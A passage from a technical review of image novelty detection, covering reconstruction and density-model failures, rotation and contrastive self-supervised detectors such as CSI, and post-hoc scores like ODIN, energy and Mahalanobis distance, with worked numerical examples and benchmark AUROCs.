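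Some of the scores are well below 0.5, which means the detector usually ranked images in the wrong order. ADGAN scored 0.390 with automobiles as the known class and 0.378 with trucks, so it usually gave the vehicles it had trained on higher novelty scores than frogs, birds and airplanes. This is probably because automobiles and trucks have many sharp edges and varied colours, which are hard to reproduce, whereas an airplane in a clear sky is easy to reproduce even for a generator that was not trained on airplanes.

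### When reconstruction fails

*When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the errors of reconstruction methods to networks that can reproduce too wide or too narrow a range of images.

A small example shows how an autoencoder can learn to reproduce more than the known images. Suppose each image has two pixels, and every known image has either only the first pixel lit, like (1, 0), or only the second, like (0, 1). A linear autoencoder that reproduces both kinds must also reproduce every sum of them. It will return (1, 1) without error, although no known image has both pixels lit. Yamaç and colleagues call this join blindness, after the mathematical term for the smallest flat space that contains all the known kinds. A nonlinear network can in principle reproduce the two kinds and nothing else, but ordinary training does not favor this,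 because it penalizes only errors on known images.

When the code is too short, the network may keep only what the known kinds have in common and lose what is specific to each. Known images then get high novelty scores too. The paper calls this meet preference.

Yamaç and colleagues looked for both problems in handwritten digits, with 4, 5 and 7 as the known classes. Lengthening the code from 2 numbers to 9 raised AUROC from 0.866 to 0.893, which suggests that the shorter code lost detail of the known digits. Even with the longer code, the autoencoder rebuilt the novel digit 1 with little error, presumably because a 1 is a single stroke that can be built from strokes in the known digits. It rebuilt the digit 8 much less accurately, which made 8 easier to detect.

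In another experiment, the researchers trained a variational autoencoder, a type that adds random noise to its codes during training, on sharp, high-quality photographs and tested it on blurred ones. Its squared error was almost nine times larger on the sharp photographs than on the most heavily blurred ones, and its average AUROC over seven blur tests was 0.133. The network preserves broad shapes but loses fine detail, so it reproduces blurred photographs more accurately because they contain little fine detail. Blur is a covariate shift, which a semantic detector should usually ignore, but the experiment shows that reconstruction error can measure how complicated an image is instead of how unfamiliar it is.

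As a remedy, the paper trains the autoencoder on damaged copies of known images. For a known image x, a damaged copy x̃ and the network's reconstruction x̂ of that copy, the added loss is

d(x̂, x) + max(0, α·d(x̃, x) − d(x̂, x̃))

where d is a measure of distance and α a positive constant. The first term pulls the reconstruction back to the undamaged image. The second penalizes the network if the reconstruction stays too close to the damaged copy, so that the network learns not to reproduce everything it receives. A second autoencoder, trained in the same way on the codes of the first, catches some novel images that the first one reproduces. With these and two smaller changes, AUROC on the digits rose to 0.929.

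On the one-class test with CIFAR-10, the full method averaged 0.717. The best earlier method in the paper's comparison scored 0.696, Deep SVDD 0.648 and a variational autoencoder 0.583. The 0.717 is somewhat generous, because the researchers followed an earlier protocol that uses novel images to choose which version of the trained network to keep. It is also well below the 0.860 that Golan and El-Yaniv reported in 2018 for their detector, which learns to recognize rotations and other transformations. Yamaç and colleagues acknowledge that their method trails such detectors on several groups of CIFAR-100 classes. They also note that its guarantees cover only the kinds of damage used in training. There is little reason to expect an artificially damaged picture of a cat to resemble a dog.

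### House numbers that look more probable than the training data

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found that a density model can assign higher likelihood to images unlike its training data than to images like it. Detection with density models relies on the opposite assumption, that unfamiliar images should have low density, which seems a firmer basis than reconstruction. They trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on CIFAR-10 and applied it to SVHN, a dataset of house numbers photographed from the street. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so lower numbers mean higher likelihood. The CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and the SVHN images 2.389.

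A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a difference of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. On average, the model made a house number around 2 to the power of 3,300 times more probable than a new photograph of the kind it had trained on. The whole distribution of scores was shifted, not just the scores of a few odd images. The same thing happened when a model trained on Fashion-MNIST was tested on handwritten digits (2.958 against 1.833 bits), and with two other kinds of density model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood.

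Nalisnick and colleagues first suspected the determinant in the flow's formula, because most of the house numbers' advantage came from that term. They then trained a version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere, which makes the term the same for all images. House numbers still received higher likelihoods than the known images. The formula of Abu Zaid and colleagues shows that, in such a flow with a simple Gaussian as p_Z, ranking images by likelihood is the same as ranking them by distance from the centre. Preventing collapse in a boundary method therefore does not guarantee that novel images will lie farther from the centre than known ones.

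For these constant-volume flows, the researchers traced the effect partly to the variance of the data. As a one-dimensional example, suppose the known data follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the novel data follow one with the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5. The novel values cluster near 0, where the density of the known data is highest. Even a perfect density model then ranks a known and a novel value in the wrong order more often than not, with an AUROC of about 0.30. Similarly, the pixel values of house-number images vary less than those of CIFAR-10 photographs.

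Li and colleagues attribute the failure of flows on raw images to a tendency to model correlations between nearby pixels instead of objects. Newer models also have this problem. Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer, a modern image generator, trained on ImageNet. It did reasonably well at flagging photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist but failed badly on pictures of textures. It could often restore texture images accurately after noise was added, even though it had never trained on the texture dataset.

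### Why a better density model need not be a better detector

Li and colleagues argue that the trouble goes deeper than the flaws of particular models. A detector should report how likely it is that an image is novel, and by Bayes' rule the odds are

P(novel | x) / P(known | x) = [p(x | novel) / p(x | known)] × [P(novel) / P(known)]

A density model trained on known images gives only p(x | known), written p(x) above. The odds also depend on p(x | novel), which the known images give no information about. A low p(x) is weak evidence of novelty if p(x | novel) is even lower, and a high p(x) is weak evidence of familiarity if p(x | novel) is even higher. Ranking images by p(x) alone would be correct if novel images were spread evenly over all possible combinations of pixel values, but then almost all novel images would look like random noise.

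In their example, known data come from N(0,1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and novel data come from N(2,1). The density model is N(μ,1), and the developer chooses μ. Setting μ = 0 describes the known data perfectly, but the novelty score then depends only on the distance from 0. It therefore treats −2 and 2 as equally novel, although novel data are common around 2 and very rare near −2, and the AUROC is about 0.86. Moving μ far to the left makes the model describe the known data very badly, but the score then rises steadily from left to right, and the AUROC increases to about 0.92, the best any detector can achieve on these two distributions. If the novel data were centred on −2 instead, the same shifted model would have an AUROC of about 0.08. The developer cannot tell from the known data alone which way to move μ.

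Li and colleagues found a similar conflict in real models. They trained flows of various sizes on photographs of faces and tested them on CIFAR-10 images. The flows that assigned the lowest likelihood to new faces were poor detectors, but beyond a certain point, flows that assigned higher likelihood had lower AUROC.

Density also reflects distinctions that may be irrelevant to the task. Li and colleagues imagine known images of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model that captures the frequency of breeds will score a typical dog as far more novel than a typical cat, even if the task is to flag other animals. Density also depends on how the image is encoded. Rescaling the pixel values unevenly changes p(x) and can change how images rank by density. The ratio of p(x | novel) to p(x | known)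 stays the same, because rescaling multiplies both by the same factor.

One proposed fix is to test whether an image is typical instead of whether its density is high. In high dimensions, the two can differ sharply. Nearly all points drawn from a standard Gaussian with 3,072 dimensions lie about 55 units from the centre (the square root of 3,072), although the density is highest at the centre. A typicality test would flag a point at the centre because draws almost never land there. Li and colleagues object that the result depends on what the test measures. If it used the average of the coordinates, which is close to 0 for nearly every draw, the centre would look typical.

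Typicality tests can do well on house numbers, but they do much worse on new kinds of object. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) reports results for many detectors with CIFAR-10 as the known data. On house numbers, the likelihood of a diffusion model had an AUROC of 0.091, while a typicality test from 2019 scored 0.870. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much like those in CIFAR-10 but show other classes, the two scored 0.521 and 0.548. A method that erases parts of an image and fills them in with a diffusion model scored 0.992 on house numbers but only 0.604 on CIFAR-100.

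Barkley and colleagues also fitted a single Gaussian, one of the simplest density models, to features from DINOv3, a large network pretrained on other images. The Gaussian scored 0.983 on house numbers and 0.970 on CIFAR-100. Because the density model is so simple, nearly all of the improvement on CIFAR-100 must have come from the features.

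## Detectors trained on tasks made from the images themselves

A network can learn useful features from the known images alone, without class labels, if developers train it on a task whose answers they already have. For example, they might rotate photographs by various angles and train the network to predict the angle. Researchers call this self-supervised learning. A network trained this way only on images of dogs may do the task well on new images of dogs and badly on images of other things, so a detector can use its mistakes as a novelty score. A detector can also discard the task after training and use only the features.

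### Naming the transformation

Golan and El-Yaniv built their detector around 72 geometric transformations. Each combines a horizontal flip or no flip, one of nine shifts, and a rotation by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The shifts move the image by a quarter of its width, a quarter of its height, both or neither, and a reflection of the image fills the gap at the edge. One of the 72 transformations leaves the image unchanged.

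Golan and El-Yaniv applied 72 transformations to each of CIFAR-10's 5,000 training pictures of dogs, producing 360,000 images, each labelled with its transformation. They then trained an ordinary classifier to identify the transformation. Three passes through this enlarged dataset took about as much training as 200 passes through the original. To tell that a dog is upside down, the network needs features such as the position of the head and legs, and the researchers expected some of these features to be specific to dogs.

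For a new image x, the detector applies all 72 transformations and runs the network on each result. The simple version of the novelty score is one minus the average probability that the network gives to the correct transformation:

score(x) = 1 − (1/k) Σ_j p_j(T_j(x))

Here k is the number of transformations, T_j(x) is the image after transformation j, and p_j is the softmax probability of label j. In an invented example, a detector trained on dogs uses only the four rotations. For a new dog, the network might assign the correct rotations probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.91, which average 0.92, so the novelty score is 0.08. For a novel object, the probabilities might be 0.7, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.4, which average 0.5, so the novelty score is 0.5. The network still does better on the novel object than guessing, which would average 0.25, but a threshold of 0.3 separates the two images.

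The simple score ignores which wrong answers the network gives. A dog facing the camera looks much the same in a mirror, so the network may split its probability between "flipped" and "not flipped". This is normal for dogs, but it raises the simple score. Golan and El-Yaniv's full method therefore models the whole list of 72 probabilities. For each transformation i, it takes the network's outputs on the training images and fits a Dirichlet distribution to them, which is a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to one. Leaving out a constant, the novelty score becomes

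score(x) = −Σ_i Σ_j (α_ij − 1) log p_j(T_i(x))

where the α_ij are the fitted parameters. If known images almost never get label j after transformation i, α_ij is below 1. Suppose it is 0.1. The label then contributes 0.9 × log p_j to the score, which is −8.3 when p_j is 0.0001, as it might be for a dog, and −1.1 when p_j is 0.3. An unexpected answer of this kind raises the novelty score by 7.2. Adding up the terms treats the transformations as independent, which Golan and El-Yaniv acknowledge is usually wrong.

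They described the simple score as only slightly worse than the full one. Bergman and Hoshen (2020), in *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*, found a bigger difference. Without the Dirichlet step, the average AUROC fell from 0.860 to 0.816 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.935 to 0.798 on Fashion-MNIST. With sandals as the known class, the simple score averaged 0.580 and varied greatly between training runs.

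### When the task separates known from novel

The full method outscored the best earlier detectors in the same comparison on all three datasets. The gain was very large on cats versus dogs (0.888, up from 0.525), smaller on CIFAR-10 (0.860, up from 0.648) and small on Fashion-MNIST (0.935, up from 0.928).

The method's scores varied by class. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.957 with automobiles as the known class and 0.955 with horses, but 0.724 with cats and 0.747 with airplanes. A one-class SVM on autoencoder codes did just as well on airplanes. On the 20 broad groups of CIFAR-100, the average was 0.787, with 0.921 for people but only 0.591 for household electrical devices and 0.580 for invertebrates other than insects. Golan and El-Yaniv attribute the low scores to the variety within such groups. Orientation may also contribute, since a crab or a worm photographed from above has no obvious right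 way up.

An experiment on handwritten digits tested how much the choice of task matters, using one digit as the known class, another as the novel class, and only two transformations. With 8 known, 3 novel, and a choice between the original image and its mirror image, AUROC was 0.646. An 8 looks almost the same in a mirror, so the network could not learn the task even on known images. With the digits swapped, AUROC was 0.957, because the network could easily tell a 3 from its mirror image but had little basis for doing so with an 8. With 8 as the known digit again, replacing the flip with a seven-pixel shift raised AUROC from 0.646 to 0.919.

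In another experiment, Golan and El-Yaniv trained the network on 3s, then took an image of a 0 and adjusted its pixels step by step to make it look less novel to the detector. After 200 steps, the 0 looked something like a 3, while real 3s hardly changed when adjusted the same way. The network had therefore learned something about the shape of a 3. They also tried blurring, sharpening and changing the brightness curve, but these transformations made detection worse, perhaps because they destroy detail that the network needs.

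The method can also fail because the task is just as easy on novel images as on known ones. Sohn and colleagues trained a rotation classifier on faces without glasses and treated faces with glasses as novel. Its AUROC was 0.514, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. Glasses do not make it harder to tell which way up a face is, so there was no reason to expect more mistakes on the novel faces. Naming transformations works as a detector only when the network can learn the task on the known class but performs it worse on the novel one. The developer can check the first condition on known images but has no way to check the second.

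### Distance to each transformation's centre

Like a softmax over classes, a softmax over transformations divides all of its probability among its labels, even when an image looks nothing like the training images however it is transformed. Bergman and Hoshen point out that training does not determine how the network divides this probability for novel images, so it may assign high probability to the correct transformation by chance.

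Their alternative replaces the final layer with distances. A network f computes the features of each transformed image, and the centre c_m is the average of these features over all training images after transformation m. Training reduces the loss

max(‖f(T_m(x)) − c_m‖² + s − min_{m′≠m} ‖f(T_m(x)) − c_m′‖², 0)

The first term is the squared distance to the correct centre, and the last distance is to the nearest wrong centre. The loss reaches zero when the correct centre is closer by at least the margin s. The method resembles Deep SVDD, but with one sphere for each transformation. Mapping every image to the same point no longer minimises the loss, because it leaves a loss of s on every image.

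The detector turns distances into probabilities with a small constant ε:

P(m | T_m(x)) = [exp(−‖f(T_m(x)) − c_m‖²) + ε] / [Σ_m′ exp(−‖f(T_m(x)) − c_m′‖²) + Mε]

where M is the number of transformations. The novelty score is −Σ_m log P(m | T_m(x)).

The constant ε matters most for images far from all the centres. Suppose there are four rotations and ε is 0.001. A known image lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from the correct centre and 9 from the others, so P is about 0.99. A novel image lies at a squared distance of 20 from the correct centre and 26 from the others. Without ε, its P would also be about 0.99, because P would depend only on the differences between the squared distances. With ε, its P is almost exactly 0.25, the same as a random guess among the four rotations. This rotation therefore adds 1.39 to the novel image's novelty score and less than 0.01 to the known image's.

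Bergman and Hoshen used Golan and El-Yaniv's network and transformations without a Dirichlet step, and raised the average AUROC to 0.882 on CIFAR-10 and 0.941 on Fashion-MNIST. The largest CIFAR-10 gain over the Dirichlet version was for frogs, from 0.834 to 0.900. On Fashion-MNIST, shirts stayed at about 0.83. Bergman and Hoshen did not test cats versus dogs. Their method also extends to tables of numbers, where it multiplies each row by random matrices instead of rotating it. Random matrices worked less well on images because they scramble the neighbouring pixels that image networks rely on.

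Distances have not outperformed softmax in every comparison. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) retrained several detectors with the same network, ResNet-18. Bergman and Hoshen's distance-based method scored 0.851 on CIFAR-10, while an ordinary rotation classifier scored 0.884 and one that also identified shifts scored 0.898. The order was the same on the CIFAR-100 groups. The network and training settings seem to matter at least as much as the choice between distances and softmax.

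### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning uses a different task, which is to recognise two altered copies of the same image. The version behind the detectors below is called SimCLR. It takes a batch of images and makes two copies of each with random changes, such as cropping, flipping, altering the colours or removing them. The network converts each copy into a vector z. Training pulls the two copies of an image together and pushes copies of different images apart. For one copy, the loss is

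loss = −log [exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / Σ_z′ exp(sim(z, z′)/τ)]

Here z⁺ is the vector of the other copy of the same image, and the sum covers z⁺ and the copies of all the other images in the batch. The cosine similarity sim is 1 for vectors that point the same way and −1 for opposite ones. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss changes with differences in similarity.

Suppose τ is 0.5, the two copies of a dog have a similarity of 0.9, and the batch contains only two other vectors, with similarities of 0.1 and −0.2. The fraction is then e^1.8/(e^1.8 + e^0.2 + e^−0.4), or about 0.76, and the loss is 0.27. If the other two similarities were both 0.8, the loss would be 0.97. Training therefore reduces the loss by separating the vectors of different images, whatever the images show.

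Pushing images apart is useful when the training images belong to many classes, but Sohn and colleagues argue that it suits a single class poorly. If all the images show dogs, the loss pushes dogs away from dogs. Deep SVDD, by contrast, draws all known images towards one point. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, so one can picture the vectors as points on a sphere. With a very large batch, the part of the loss that pushes images apart is lowest when the points cover the sphere evenly. If the vectors for known dogs already cover the whole sphere, the vector for a cat will be close to one of them wherever it lies.

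Sohn and colleagues looked for this effect in networks trained on single classes of CIFAR-10. When they trained with large batches and fitted a one-class SVM to the vectors that the loss acts on, the detectors did only slightly better than guessing. Across networks trained with various batch sizes, with and without a modification described below, AUROC had a correlation of 0.91 with a measure of how unevenly the vectors were spread. A batch of 32 images worked best, which is very small for contrastive learning. With fewer than 16, the network failed to learn useful features.

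Plain contrastive training is still useful on one class if the detector takes its features from an earlier layer or uses a suitable score. Sohn and colleagues reached 0.890 on CIFAR-10 in this way, and Tack and colleagues reached 0.879. Both groups then found that using rotated copies improved these results considerably.

### CSI and rotated copies

People who train networks with SimCLR usually leave rotation out of the random changes made to each image because it tends to make the features worse. Tack and colleagues found that it also hurt novelty detection. When they added rotations, so that training pulled the features of a dog image and its rotated copy together, AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.879 to 0.765. Their method, CSI (contrasting shifted instances), instead treats the rotated copy as a different image and pushes the features of the two apart.

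Each dog image enters the batch in four orientations. The network still learns to match two random crops of the upright dog, but it now also learns to separate them from the same dog rotated by 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Tack and colleagues treat the rotated copies as stand-ins for novel images, so that the network learns to separate dogs from something else as well as from each other. CSI also trains a small classifier on the features to predict the rotation, much as Golan and El-Yaniv did. Separating rotated copies alone gave an AUROC of 0.916, predicting the rotation alone gave 0.886, and combining the two gave 0.943.

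Developers can choose a transformation without using novel images. Tack and colleagues trained a plain contrastive network on known images and measured how well it distinguished them from transformed copies. AUROC was 0.852 for rotation, 0.838 for cutting the image into pieces and shuffling them, and 0.692 for a filter that shows only edges. When CSI used these transformations, its scores were in the same order, at 0.943, 0.907 and 0.883. The best transformation depends on the images. On photographs of textures, which look much the same from any angle, CSI did worse than plain contrastive learning when it used rotation, but better when it used random noise.

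CSI's basic novelty score compares a new image x with every training image x_m:

score(x) = −max_m sim(z(x_m), z(x)) × ‖z(x)‖

An image gets a low score if its vector is long and points in nearly the same direction as some training image's vector. The loss doesn't depend on length, but Tack and colleagues found that training still made the vectors of known images longer than those of novel ones. They suspect that lengthening two vectors is an easier way to make their directions agree than moving them closer together. On CIFAR-10, length alone gave an AUROC of 0.927, similarity alone gave 0.901, and their product gave 0.933.

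The full score applies this formula to all four rotations of the image and adds the logits that the small classifier gives to the correct rotations, with weights that keep any one rotation from dominating. It also averages over randomly cropped and recoloured copies, and using 40 copies instead of 4 raised AUROC from 0.922 to 0.941. Comparing an image with every training image is slow, but clustering the training images and keeping only the centres cut the number of comparisons by 99% and reduced AUROC by only 0.001. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) still describes CSI's results as state of the art, but describes its rules for combining scores as heuristic, with room for improvement.

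CSI's AUROC was highest with automobiles as the known class, at 0.991, and lowest with cats, at 0.864. Tack and colleagues also reported AUROC for every pair of known and novel classes, which separates near novelty from far novelty. With cats known, AUROC was 0.928 for ships but 0.670 for dogs. With deer known, it was only 0.690 for horses. The score also depended on which class in a pair was known. With dogs known and cats novel, it was 0.903. With trucks known and automobiles novel, it was 0.723, and with the roles reversed it was 0.950. Most of the low scores involve classes that look alike, but AUROC was also low, at 0.741, with airplanes known and automobiles novel.

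### Learning features first and fitting a detector afterwards

Golan and El-Yaniv's score comes from the same classifier that learned the task. Sohn and colleagues separated the two jobs. They train a network on a self-made task, discard the layers that perform the task, and fit a simple one-class model to the features of the known images. The model can be a one-class SVM or kernel density estimation, both of which do poorly on the raw pixels of photographs. For kernel density estimation, the novelty score is

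score(x) = −(1/γ) log Σ_m exp(−γ‖f(x) − f(x_m)‖²)

which is low when many training images have features close to those of x.

Sohn and colleagues trained a rotation classifier and compared two ways of scoring images with it, using either its predictions or a kernel density estimate fitted to its features. Adding the density estimate as a second stage raised AUROC from 0.868 to 0.893 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.874 to 0.946 on Fashion-MNIST, but made almost no difference on cats versus dogs. On a dataset of manufacturing defects, where they applied the method to small patches of each image, AUROC rose from 0.710 to 0.835. The features evidently contain information about the known class that isn't needed to predict rotations.

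They also inserted several extra layers, called a projection head, between the features and the task. The last layers of a network tend to specialise in its task and lose other information. With a projection head, most of this specialisation happens in layers that the detector discards. Adding the projection head raised the score of rotation features to 0.913 on CIFAR-10 and 0.958 on Fashion-MNIST.

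Sohn and colleagues, working independently of Tack and colleagues, also treated rotated copies as separate images in contrastive learning, but they explain the benefit differently. In their account, the network has to spread four orientations over the sphere, so the upright images can occupy a smaller part of it and leave room for novel images elsewhere. They found that treating mirror images as separate also helps, with an AUROC of 0.907 on CIFAR-10. A mirrored dog is still an ordinary picture of a dog, so it is hard to see it as a stand-in for something novel. This favours Sohn and colleagues' explanation, although both effects could be at work.

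The table gives average AUROCs in one-class tests. CSI's developers did not report results on Fashion-MNIST or cats versus dogs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Cats versus dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golan and El-Yaniv, with Dirichlet score | 0.860 | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| Bergman and Hoshen | 0.882 | 0.941 | – |
| CSI | 0.943 | – | – |
| Sohn and colleagues, rotation features and density estimate | 0.913 | 0.958 | 0.864 |
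| Sohn and colleagues, plain contrastive features and SVM | 0.890 | 0.939 | 0.877 |
| Sohn and colleagues, contrastive features with rotated copies and SVM | 0.925 | 0.948 | 0.896 |

No single method does best on every dataset. Rotation prediction does best on clothing but worst on pets, where contrastive learning with rotated copies does best. Results on pets have improved by less than one point since 2018. On CIFAR-10, part of CSI's lead comes from averaging over many copies of each test image, whereas Sohn and colleagues ran each image through the network once. Their score rose to 0.937 when they added mirror images to the rotated copies, and to 0.946 when they combined 25 networks. They chose the batch size and several other settings using 500 novel images from CIFAR-10, which may inflate their results on that dataset, but they kept the same settings for the others.

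Some classes remain difficult. On cats versus dogs, the contrastive detector with rotated copies scored 0.916 when cats were the known class and 0.875 when dogs were. Within CIFAR-10, cats were still its hardest class, at 0.831. On Fashion-MNIST, rotation features scored 0.994 on sneakers but 0.859 on shirts, where a one-class SVM on raw pixels did almost as well. A network trained on rotated shirts learns about collars and sleeves, which coats and pullovers mostly have too.

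The methods can learn useful features from relatively few images. Sohn and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-10 images used to learn the features but always fitted the one-class model to all 5,000. Contrastive learning with rotated copies matched the features of a larger network pretrained on ImageNet with 100 images. Rotation prediction needed 250, and plain contrastive learning needed 1,000.

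Separating the stages also helps when the training data accidentally includes novel images. A developer with a large unsorted collection and as few as 50 images known to be clean can train the network's features on the collection and fit the one-class model to the clean images. In this setup, contrastive features improved as the share of novel images in the collection rose, because learning to separate images from one another also separates known images from novel ones. Rotation features got worse, because the network also learned to recognize the rotations of novel images.

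### Photographs with no right way up

All these methods use rotations, and most photographs in the standard datasets are upright. Hermary, Gaudillière and colleagues argue in *Removing Geometric Bias in One-Class Anomaly Detection with Adaptive Feature Perturbation* (2025) that the best-performing detectors owe their success to this regularity. A rotated car looks wrong because people rarely photograph cars upside down, but a satellite in orbit can appear at any angle.

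Hermary and colleagues built a detector that does not use rotation. It slightly distorts features from a network pretrained on ImageNet to create artificial novel examples, then trains a small classifier to tell them from the originals. On CIFAR-10 it scored 0.845, below most of the rotation methods. On computer-generated images of spacecraft, with satellites as known and debris as novel, it scored 0.77, compared with 0.69 for a similar method that distorts pixels. These scores are somewhat optimistic because they kept the version of each network that scored best on the evaluation images. They did not run any rotation method on the spacecraft images, so their main claim is untested where it should matter most.

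An earlier experiment by Sohn and colleagues fills part of this gap. They rotated the CIFAR-10 images by random angles before training, so the images had no consistent upright orientation. The score of rotation features dropped to 0.607, while contrastive learning with rotated copies stayed at 0.924. Dependence on upright photographs is therefore a serious problem for detectors that learn to predict rotations, but apparently not for every method that uses rotations. CSI includes both kinds of training, and its poor result on textures suggests that it shares some of the problem. Tack and colleagues mention aerial photographs and close-ups of steel as practical cases where rotation would be the wrong choice.

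### Classes that the task does not need

*Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?* raises a more general objection. In this paper, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove that a detector trained without labels must fail when its task has nothing to do with the classes. Suppose an image consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂. The task depends only on x₁, and the class depends only on x₂. Training that compresses the image as far as the task allows will produce features z that satisfy

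I(x₂; z) = 0

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Features that reveal nothing about x₂ cannot separate known classes from novel ones, whatever score the detector computes from them. Selecting training images by class does not help, because the selection depends on x₂ and leaves x₁ unchanged.

For example, the classes in a set of faces might be expressions, such as anger or surprise. A rotation classifier can tell which way up a face is from the position of the hair and chin, so it can ignore the expression. Real tasks and classes are rarely completely independent, and real networks do not compress images perfectly. Sohn and colleagues succeeded with features from an earlier layer, which shows that information the task does not need can survive training. The theorem therefore describes an extreme case, and experiments are needed to find out how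 close real problems come to it.

Yang, Yu and Desell used three image collections showing 7 facial expressions, 196 car models and 101 dishes. They randomly chose a quarter of the classes in each as novel and trained on the rest without labels, much like a hold-out-class test with several classes removed at once. Rotation features gave AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.51, no better than guessing. The better of two scores based on contrastive features gave 0.550 on faces, 0.527 on cars and 0.644 on food. Contrastive features did reasonably well when the researchers split CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in the same way, probably because those classes look less alike.

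The result is stronger evidence against rotation prediction than against contrastive learning. The researchers included rotation among the random changes in their contrastive training, so it pulled rotated copies of an image together. The same choice lowered AUROC by 11 points in Tack and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10. The researchers also did not test CSI or the version by Sohn and colleagues, both of which push rotated copies apart.

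Newer features have also outperformed CSI on at least one test of new objects. When Tack and colleagues trained CSI on all of CIFAR-10 without labels, it scored 0.998 with house numbers as the novel images and 0.892 with CIFAR-100. In 2026, Barkley and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to DINOv3 features, which scored slightly lower on house numbers but much higher on CIFAR-100, at 0.970. DINOv3 learned its features from far more images than the 50,000 available to CSI.

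Class labels also provide information about which differences matter. An ordinary classifier trained on labelled images, using its highest softmax probability as the score, reached AUROCs of 0.708 on faces, 0.692 on cars and 0.788 on food. It did better than any of the detectors trained only on the unlabelled known images, but with a threshold that accepted 95% of known images, it still accepted 81% to 89% of the novel ones.

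## Detectors that read the classifier's own outputs and features

A classifier computes features and logits for every image it receives, and a detector can reuse them with almost no extra computation. Researchers call such detectors post-hoc because developers add them to a finished classifier without changing its weights or accuracy. The classifier was trained only to tell known classes apart, so the detector's performance depends on how much information the features and logits carry about classes that were absent from training.

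### Scores from the logits

The baseline novelty score is one minus the highest softmax probability:

score(x) = 1 − max_i p_i

It ignores evidence that counts equally against every class, because softmax cancels it.

ODIN, the detector from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, makes two changes to this baseline. It divides the logits by a temperature T before applying softmax, and it shifts every pixel by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the highest probability:

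p_i(x; T) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log max_i p_i(x; T))

The novelty score is then 1 − max_i p_i(x̃; T). The shift tends to raise the probability more for known images than for novel ones, which widens the gap between their scores. The most common temperature is 1,000, which is so large that exp(z_i/T) is very nearly 1 + z_i/T. With K classes and an average logit of z̄, the highest probability becomes

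max_i p_i ≈ (1/K) × [1 + (max_i z_i − z̄)/T]

At this temperature, ODIN ranks images by how far the top logit is above the average logit, so all the other classes affect the score equally. The ordinary softmax score depends mostly on the gap between the top logit and the next-highest ones. Adding the same number to every logit changes neither score.

The maximum logit score keeps the information that softmax cancels:

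score(x) = −max_i z_i

*Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) recommends this score because the feature vectors of novel images tend to be shorter than those of known ones. Logits are weighted sums of the features, so shorter vectors generally produce smaller logits. Softmax then removes much of this difference.

The energy score combines all the logits:

score(x) = −log Σ_i exp(z_i)

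The highest softmax probability is exp(max_i z_i) divided by Σ_i exp(z_i), so the energy score equals −max_i z_i + log(max_i p_i). If two images have the same top logit, the more ambiguous one therefore gets a lower novelty score from energy but a higher one from softmax.

Suppose we give two photographs to a classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks. One shows an airplane beside a fuel truck, and its logits are 6 for airplane, 0 for cat and 5 for truck. The other shows a dog, and its logits are −1, 3 and −2 in the same order. For the airplane photograph, the exponentials of the logits add up to 403.4 + 1 + 148.4 = 552.8. The highest softmax probability is 403.4/552.8, or 0.73, and the energy score is −log 552.8, or −6.32. For the dog photograph, the sum is 20.6, the highest probability is 0.98 and the energy score is −3.02.

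| Score | Airplane and truck | Dog | Ranked as more novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minus highest softmax probability | 0.27 | 0.02 | Airplane and truck |
| ODIN with T = 1,000 and no pixel shift | 0.66589 | 0.66567 | Airplane and truck |
| Maximum logit | −6 | −3 | Dog |
| Energy | −6.32 | −3.02 | Dog |

Softmax and ODIN flag the airport scene because two known labels fit it, while maximum logit and energy flag the dog because none of its logits is large. The numbers are invented, and they make maximum logit and energy look better. If the dog image had produced a logit of 9 for cat, all four scores would have ranked it as less novel than the airport scene.

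### Scores from the features

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features f(x) lie from the nearest known class. The developer computes the average features μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how features vary within classes. The score is

score(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The covariance matrix puts distances on a common scale. Suppose two independent features have standard deviations of 10 and 1 within a class. A distance of 10 units from the class average in the first feature adds 1 to an image's score, because known images often differ that much, while the same distance in the second feature adds 100. The method amounts to fitting a Gaussian density to each class's features.

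There are two common variants. Relative Mahalanobis also fits one Gaussian to all the known features and subtracts the distance to it, which reduces the influence of features that vary a lot regardless of class. Mahalanobis++, from 2025, scales every feature vector to length 1 before measuring distances.

The nearest-neighbour score makes no assumption about the shape of each class. It also usually scales the features to length 1, giving u(x), and measures the distance to the k-th closest training image:

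score(x) = ‖u(x) − u_(k)‖

A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a single odd training image. The detector has to store the features of all the training images, while the Mahalanobis score needs only the class averages and one matrix.

### Ahmed and Courville's hold-out-class experiments

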